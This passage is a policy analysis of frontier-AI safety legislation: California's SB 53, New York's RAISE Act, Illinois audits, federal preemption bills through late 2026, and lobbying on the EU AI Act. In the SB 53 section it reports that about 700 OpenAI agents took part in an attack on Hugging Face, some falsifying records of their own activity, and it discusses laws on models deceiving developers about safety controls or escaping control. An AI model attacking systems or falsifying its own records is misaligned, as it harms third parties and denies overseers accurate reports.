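Wiener added the transparency rules in July, three weeks after the working group reported and about a week after the US Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and risk assessments and report serious incidents. Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. It also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue,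 to spare start-ups.

On 5 September, a week before the final votes, Wiener narrowed the bill considerably.

| Subject | Late July 2025 | After 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million; smaller frontier developers publish a short report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
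| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who assess, manage or address critical safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Loss of control that a company must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property or money | If it causes death or injury |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | Over 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion |
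| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted |

The committee's September analysis says the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns, but does not say which opponent wanted which change. The best guide is a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that companies had to publish. They had also worried about trade secrets and security, which explains why assessments of internal models became confidential. They saw no need for special whistleblower rules for one industry, and Wiener partly accommodated them by removing contractors from those rules. They still objected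 to the lowered penalty, calling $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

The trade groups opposed an exemption based on company size, arguing that small firms could build dangerous models too. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had rivalled American ones. The working group had given the same warning about thresholds based on company size. Wiener raised the revenue threshold anyway, but he also extended the requirements for incident reports and a basic transparency report to every developer above 10^26 operations, including some that the July version had exempted. The lower casualty figure also made the bill slightly broader. Dropping the audits, however, went directly against the working group's advice.

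None of the three associations moved to support the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that Wiener held talks with TechNet and that Anthropic gave technical assistance. The sponsors seem to have had less warning of the changes, since in their letter in the Senate's analysis of the final text they still praise the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope, which the amendments had just removed.

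Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after Wiener narrowed it. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. The endorsement made it harder for opponents to claim that a frontier developer could not comply. It also shows how little the bill required of Anthropic, which was already publishing a safety policy and reports on its models. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back on these practices. That is a good reason to make voluntary promises binding, but it also gives a company that keeps them a commercial reason to want its rivals bound. No legislator is on record as changing a vote because of the letter.

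Winshell gives the final votes as 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The Senate had passed the whistleblower version unanimously, so the bill lost some support once it included the new duties. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Large frontier developers must now write, publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone's life is in immediate danger, they must tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

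Developers must also report when a model deceives them about its own safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes this as the first requirement of its kind in the world. It is also the best evidence in the bill's text of AI risk groups' influence, because few unions or parents' groups were worried about models that lie to their developers, although the working group had also discussed the danger.

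The whistleblower protection ended up as the weakest provision. The law does not protect outside testers and auditors, or most of a company's own employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the remaining provision protects people less than it appears to. Many of the people best placed to notice a problem work for outside testing firms, so their exclusion was a real loss for the sponsors, whose original bill had been largely about whistleblowers.

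### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. IBM and Meta argued that small developers would struggle to comply, according to PYMNTS. Bores replied that the bill would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

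The bill was tougher than California's. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did early in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties and replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold. They kept New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

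| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risks; no release if one remains | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety plan; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
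| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 |

Both governors removed or rejected a rule that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but accepted a duty to publish and report. MultiState thought that matching California would also help, since aligned laws in two large states would be easier to defend against federal preemption.

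The evidence for nonprofit influence is weaker in New York than in California. In New York, a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator who introduces it, and bills have no official list of the outside groups behind the text. Encode writes that it "formally sponsored" SB 53 but only that it "helped pass" the RAISE Act. California's text clearly influenced New York's final version, but Governor Hochul weakened the bill its supporters had got through the legislature when she aligned it with California's.

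### Audits in Illinois

Illinois restored one of the duties California had dropped. SB 315, which Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Legislators modelled the rest of the bill on the California and New York laws, and it passed with broad support. California's committee had thought auditors would need until 2030 to build enough capacity, but Illinois chose to require audits sooner.

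The main weakness of a transparency law is that a company writes its own safety framework and then reports on its own compliance. Audits address this by having someone else check compliance, but they don't make the framework stricter, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

Encode lists SB 315 among its successes and says it was with Pritzker at the signing. The invitation shows that the governor's office valued Encode's support, but is weak evidence of who wrote the bill. Requirements for published safety frameworks have continued to spread, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar ones in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

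The legislators behind the three laws, Wiener, Bores and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois, now also work together. In 2026 they asked AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outsiders checking that the companies did so. None of the three laws can require such a slowdown. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, says the pact would not replace legislation.

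### The first test of SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first test of SB 53. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and some falsified records of their own activity. AI risk groups had warned about this kind of loss of control, and OpenAI was one of the companies the law was written for. But in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

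The September 2025 amendments are probably the reason. The July text would have required a report if a loss of control damaged property or money, or if a model used deception to undermine its developer's monitoring. The final text requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died at Hugging Face. Deception must be reported only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wiener told Pho that Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law over SB 1047.

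California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

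No penalty under SB 53 itself is publicly known. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which Ziosi wrote with twelve others, calls the law a critical first step but says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors' careers show how small this field is. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

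Funding is also uncertain. Under an earlier version of the bill, incident reports would have gone to the Department of Justice, which estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new funds. The first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, along with advice on whether the 10^26 threshold still makes sense.

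No developer is known to have challenged SB 53 in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over other state laws, including a California law on disclosing training data (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out a possible case against laws like SB 53 in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that the US Constitution leaves the national market to Congress, and that a state may not impose costs on other states that far exceed its own benefits. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

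### Fifty rulebooks

The most common objection to state laws is that companies will face a different set of rules in every state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending nationwide, over 130 of them in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He argued that the burden would hold the United States back in competing with China, and that California and New York should not set policy for the whole country.

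The count of 1,000 bills exaggerates the problem for frontier developers, because it includes bills on deepfakes, hiring software and other subjects. The three laws on frontier models are similar, and one well-written safety framework should meet most of their requirements. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal standard that is at least as strict, so a company could comply with both at once. Some conservatives accept the general approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

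The state rules still differ. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois's measure includes an audit requirement that the other two lack. Companies will probably follow the strictest rule on each point everywhere. That would solve much of the practical problem but strengthen Thierer's complaint about democracy, since people in Texas would live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. The states' best answer is that Congress could replace those rules whenever it agreed on national ones.

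### Who holds the pen

Critics also object that unelected groups are writing the laws. Encode, which has ten staff, has had a part in the laws of three of the largest states. Its defenders can reply that California's public bill analyses name the sponsors. Companies and trade associations also sponsor California bills, and they shaped this one. Elected politicians kept control throughout. Wiener decided which amendments to accept, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over its sponsors' objections.

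The sponsors of SB 53 were public in April 2025, but influence on the bill's later changes is harder to trace. Wiener made his largest cuts six days before the committee's last hearing, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The public record shows every word that changed that week, but not who asked for each change. Most of the changes favoured the companies, so the influence that is hardest to trace was probably theirs.

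## Federal law: resisting preemption and bargaining over a national statute

Congress can override every state law on frontier AI with one clause in a federal statute, so the groups that had won in California and New York also had to defend those wins in Washington. Blocking a bill is easier for a small organisation than passing one. A bill has to survive a series of votes, usually including one in which 60 of 100 senators agree to end debate, and its opponents need to stop it only once. They don't have to agree on a replacement, and a lobbyist with a modest budget can concentrate on a few undecided members.

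A coalition letter makes this work easier. One group drafts the text, collects signatures from others and sends it to congressional leaders, whose staff can quickly see which constituencies a vote would upset. Some letters also list a few terms that a bill must meet to win the signatories' support. This makes it harder for a bill's sponsor to win over children's groups with a clause on chatbots, for example, while ignoring everyone else. But the signatories aren't bound by the letter, so a group can still accept a good offer.

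### A complete bill that nobody introduced

The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, drafted a complete federal statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It published the draft in April 2024, but no member of Congress introduced it. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers by level of concern and would have required developers of the riskier systems to get a permit from a new federal agency. It would also have allowed the government to order an emergency halt and set civil and criminal penalties for violators.

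The group ran out of money in the spring of 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations and argued that funders were spending too much on research and too little on advocacy, but he did not raise enough to keep the staff. A group has few results to show donors when no legislator will introduce the permit system it proposes. A dedicated regulator, emergency orders and licensing reappeared in the 2026 bills, though no known record connects those bills to the center's draft.

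### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the clause would have put "essentially nothing" in their place.

Supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules bar provisions with no real effect on the budget from such bills, so Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz made the freeze a condition of receiving federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the clause if Democrats stayed united.

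Opposition to the freeze was broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and so did about 260 state legislators. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to drop it. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and musicians feared it would block a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and the Future of Life Institute also lobbied against it. In a newspaper article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the freeze too blunt.

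Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. She withdrew from the deal a day later, saying that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

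That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once his deal had collapsed, and without it the vote would have been close.

The AI risk groups gained a great deal from the freeze's defeat. They can claim some of the credit, but probably only a small share, and others could probably have won without them. Blackburn's stated reasons for opposing the freeze were children, privacy and artists, and the governors who opposed it belonged to the party that had written it. No senator is known to have switched sides because of catastrophic risk, and the main state laws on that subject didn't exist yet.

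### The order of December 2025

House leaders revived preemption that autumn, trying to add it to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. He also told other agencies to look for federal rules that might override state ones, and two of his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

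A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked mainly as a threat. It may have made some state legislators more cautious, but that is hard to measure. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois still added compulsory audits the following July. No court is known to have struck down any of the three frontier laws because of the order.

The administration's own interests then shifted. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a related model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the legal basis was questionable and the lack of due process was a serious problem.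 The episode gave people on both sides a reason to want a statute.

### The June draft

The week before, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing it as a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 freeze and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner.

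The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year and the power to license private auditors. In return, it would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

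The risk groups had already got a good deal into this text, mostly through California. Bullock found that parts of the transparency section were copied "almost verbatim" from SB 53, which Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored. This is documentary evidence that wording from their bill reached Congress.

Federal rules could also have done more than the state laws. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits but lets companies choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for the frameworks, and CAISI could have written rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

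The groups still opposed the draft because it would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That week ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the attention to loss of control but said the draft did not justify overriding the states.

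Much of the dispute was about how far the clause reached. Trahan's office said the clause would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws. Because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", nobody could be sure how courts would read it. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance as written. He thought most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral if it replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk, and did so with federal rules on the same subjects. He also wanted protection for employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and a clear penalty for companies that ignore their auditors.

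### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It covered only frontier models, and its duties grew with the size of the developer. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

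| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed private body |

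A licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

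Preemption became narrower but permanent. States would no longer be able to regulate developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but laws protecting children and most rules on how people use AI would survive. Trahan's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The arrangement was close to the exchange Bullock had described.

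Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both quotes were selected for *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The release's statement that seven weeks of feedback had narrowed the preemption is more useful, because it comes from the office that made the change. But the "stakeholders" who gave feedback would include companies as well as nonprofits. Other events also added pressure to narrow the preemption, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that same month.

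ARI still refused to support the bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the gap would have lasted at least six months even if the department met its deadline. Carson also disliked the loss of the three-year limit, and ARI noted that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. His most important objection was that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks. The government could step in afterwards, but only if the danger was imminent.

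### The Senate talks and the letter of 16 September

Congress was slow to act on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays terms that Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government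 would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

Two days after Stan's article, ARI and 19 other organisations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The letter (ARI, 2026) sets three conditions that the signatories call "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. The government must set binding safety standards rather than let companies write their own. Independent evaluation must be compulsory, including before a company uses a model internally. Federal law must set a minimum and leave states free to add stricter rules.

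Fewer than half of the signatories were AI risk groups. The others included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organisation that works on marriage and children. All of them signed a text stating that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A consumer magazine's publisher would have been unlikely to sign that a few years earlier. Whistleblower protection and extra rules for children's chatbots mattered a great deal to some signatories but were left for later to keep the common list short.

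The signatories also asked for more than a swap of state rules for federal ones, which Bullock had thought in July would satisfy the safety community. After a summer of AI incidents and resignations from the labs, they had reason to think they could hold out for better terms.

The senators met much of the first demand, with a duty of care and a power to block releases, but their plan to override state laws was incompatible with the third. Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that a bill might appear the following week. No text of the deal is known to have been published by early December.

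Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The draft accepted compulsory evaluation, as the coalition wanted, but it would also preempt some state laws. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had advocated these policies openly since June.

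### The proposals of November

Two House proposals released on 19 November took the opposite approach to state laws. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The three published a full draft on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act, at about the same time.

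Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would give a regulator in the Commerce Department charge of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Set against the September letter, the 2026 proposals look like this:

| Proposal | Government sets binding safety standards | Independent evaluation is compulsory | States may go further |
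|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Only minimum requirements for companies' own frameworks | Yes, by private bodies | No |
| Senate talks, September | A general duty of care | Unsettled | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | No | Yes, by private bodies | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval needed before release | Yes, by private bodies | Yes |

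The SAFE AI Act meets all three demands and goes further. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for harm that their models unintentionally caused to other people. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

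The coalition asked for a federal floor in September, and by December three bills included one. The coalition may have influenced them, since the timing is suggestive and Beyer said he was consulting "experts and safety leaders", but none of the sponsors has said that the letter changed the text. Beyer also cited the recent AI incidents, and the proposals came out two weeks after elections in which Democrats, who had been less keen on preemption, gained dozens of House seats.

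Trahan also seems to have lost her Republican partner by keeping the state laws. Obernolte, who had spent months seeking a Democrat to support preemption, is not a formal sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, and none can become law without many more Republican votes in the Senate or a change in its rules.

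### Whether to hold out

Congress had passed no binding safety law for frontier AI by early December 2026, and the White House was filling the gap on its own. A White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, but no statute backed the deadline.

The case for accepting a weaker bill is that even a flawed law would at least start building federal capacity. Bullock argues that only the national government has the expertise and legal powers to manage the most serious risks, and that it needs years to build a competent regulator. On this view, while the groups defend the states' disclosure rules, no federal agency is learning to do harder regulatory work.

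Carson answers that a weak federal law with permanent preemption could be worse than none. Congress rarely returns to a subject it has just dealt with, and states would have lost the power to correct its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act of July would have cancelled three existing state laws before their replacements were ready. The argument is weaker against a law whose preemption expires after three years, such as the draft ARI turned down in June, although that draft's preemption was also much broader.

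So far the groups have lost little by waiting, because the bills' texts have moved closer to their positions since June. That could change if Congress loses interest or the companies find a better offer. The bills have also almost run out of time, because any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

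## Amending the EU AI Act

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Congress was still bargaining over in December 2026. The AI Act includes a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no such chapter, so anyone who wanted one had to persuade the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council.

### The gap in the first draft

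The Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and migration. Most other uses would face few or no requirements.

A large language model has no single use, so its developer could escape these rules. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have had to show that the tool was accurate and secure, even though it had not chosen the training data and might be unable to inspect the model. The model's developer would have had to do little more than cooperate, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the later negotiations. The Commission seems to have intended this. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) cites Council minutes showing that the Commission saw no need to define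 general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly.

### Three people in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, as work on the draft began. Its team of three included Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who directed its European policy, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. The team's spending is harder to establish. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a profile of another group drawn from the EU Transparency Register, notes that non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. The institute's entry in the German parliament's register, Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), lists three people who lobby for it but declares no spending and no staff time for 2025.

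The institute used most of the opportunities to influence legislation that EU procedure offers. It commented on the Commission's white paper before the draft appeared, as Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* records, and published a position paper on the draft in August 2021. In March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, spoke to a Parliament hearing by video link and asked for general-purpose systems to comply with Article 15 of the draft, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). That spring the institute also ran a workshop for MEPs' assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor. Assistants were a sensible choice of audience. One told Schyns that lobbyists get more from meeting assistants than from meeting members, because assistants and political advisers do the drafting.

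The institute's main argument, as Tegmark put it, was that the draft would shift liability from American and Chinese developers to the European companies that used their systems. Accepting this argument did not require a belief in catastrophe. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had its own reasons to agree.

In May 2022, France, which chaired the Council for the first half of that year, proposed that the Act cover general-purpose AI. Developers would have had to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and run a risk management system. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the proposal under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The same month, the institute published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which made recommendations on four of the Act's articles.

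The institute also runs a website with the text of the Act, a tool that helps companies check which duties apply to them, and a newsletter about the law. These services give officials and company lawyers who might never read the institute's position papers a reason to know about it. They also give it a reputation for accuracy that it has to protect. The services probably helped the institute get meetings, but people can rely on its summary of the law without agreeing with its proposed amendments.

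### The companies' case

Google, Microsoft and their trade associations wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model for a high-risk use. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that it saw no need for a specific section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer could not comply with rules written for particular uses if it did not know what a customer would do with a general tool. The US government sent a paper with similar objections.

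The companies reasonably objected that the high-risk rules assume a developer can describe a system's purpose. But their solution would have left much of the work to their customers, who were least able to do it because they lacked information that the developer had.

Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and used freedom of information requests and the Parliament's records. By mid-January 2023 MEPs had reported 1,012 meetings about AI, and industry and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of them. Google had 28, Microsoft 14 and Meta 10. The Future of Life Institute was not in the top ten, although several consumer and digital rights groups were. These figures leave out a lot, because most MEPs did not have to report meetings and assistants never had to. Contacts with national governments were even harder to trace.

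The early amendments favored the companies. In December 2022, under the Czech presidency, the Council adopted a position that left the details of any rules for general-purpose AI to a later Commission decision. Developers could avoid those rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. Schyns thought strict duties were now "highly unlikely".

### ChatGPT and the attempted exemption

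OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. By January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators and started a debate about whether the systems needed specific laws. Parliament was still working on its own position, so it had time to respond. In June 2023 it voted to require developers of foundation models (its term for large models that others build on) to test for and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

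In July the institute published Brakel and Uuk (2023), an *FLI Position Paper* with suggested wording for the final negotiations. In October Google (2023) argued that any extra tier of rules should depend on tests of what a model can do, "not compute, user number or training data", and that voluntary codes should settle the details.

In November France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct and short published descriptions of each model. France had reversed its position in 18 months. It now had a national champion in Mistral AI, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies could ignore a voluntary code, as X had shown by leaving the EU's code on disinformation.

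According to LobbyFacts, staff of The Future Society also spoke to members of commissioners' private offices on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November, the last two times within about two weeks of the deal. The register lists the AI Act as the subject of each conversation, but not what anyone asked for. The Future Society declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and a total budget of €1.99 million for 2023. That budget included €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute, so the two groups were not wholly independent of each other.

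Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. They kept binding rules for models but, as a concession to the three governments, let developers show compliance through a code of practice. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### The institute's wording and the final articles

The table compares the July 2023 proposals with the Act.

| What Brakel and Uuk proposed | What the Act contains |
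|---|---|
| One category that includes foundation models and generative AI | One category, general-purpose AI models |
| The same duties for every general-purpose system | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; safety duties only for models with systemic risk |
| No escape for developers that exclude high-risk uses in their instructions | Duties on models apply whatever the instructions say |
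| Outside assessors certify systems before release | Developers evaluate their own models; the Commission may inspect them |
| Developers check who their customers are and how they use the system | No such duty |
| An independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Developers tell regulators about planned releases | Developers notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold, or when they know it will |
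| Approved researchers get access to advanced systems | No such right |

On scope, the institute got a single category and closed the loophole in the Council's text. It did not get most of the outside checks it proposed, including independent certification, customer checks and access for researchers.

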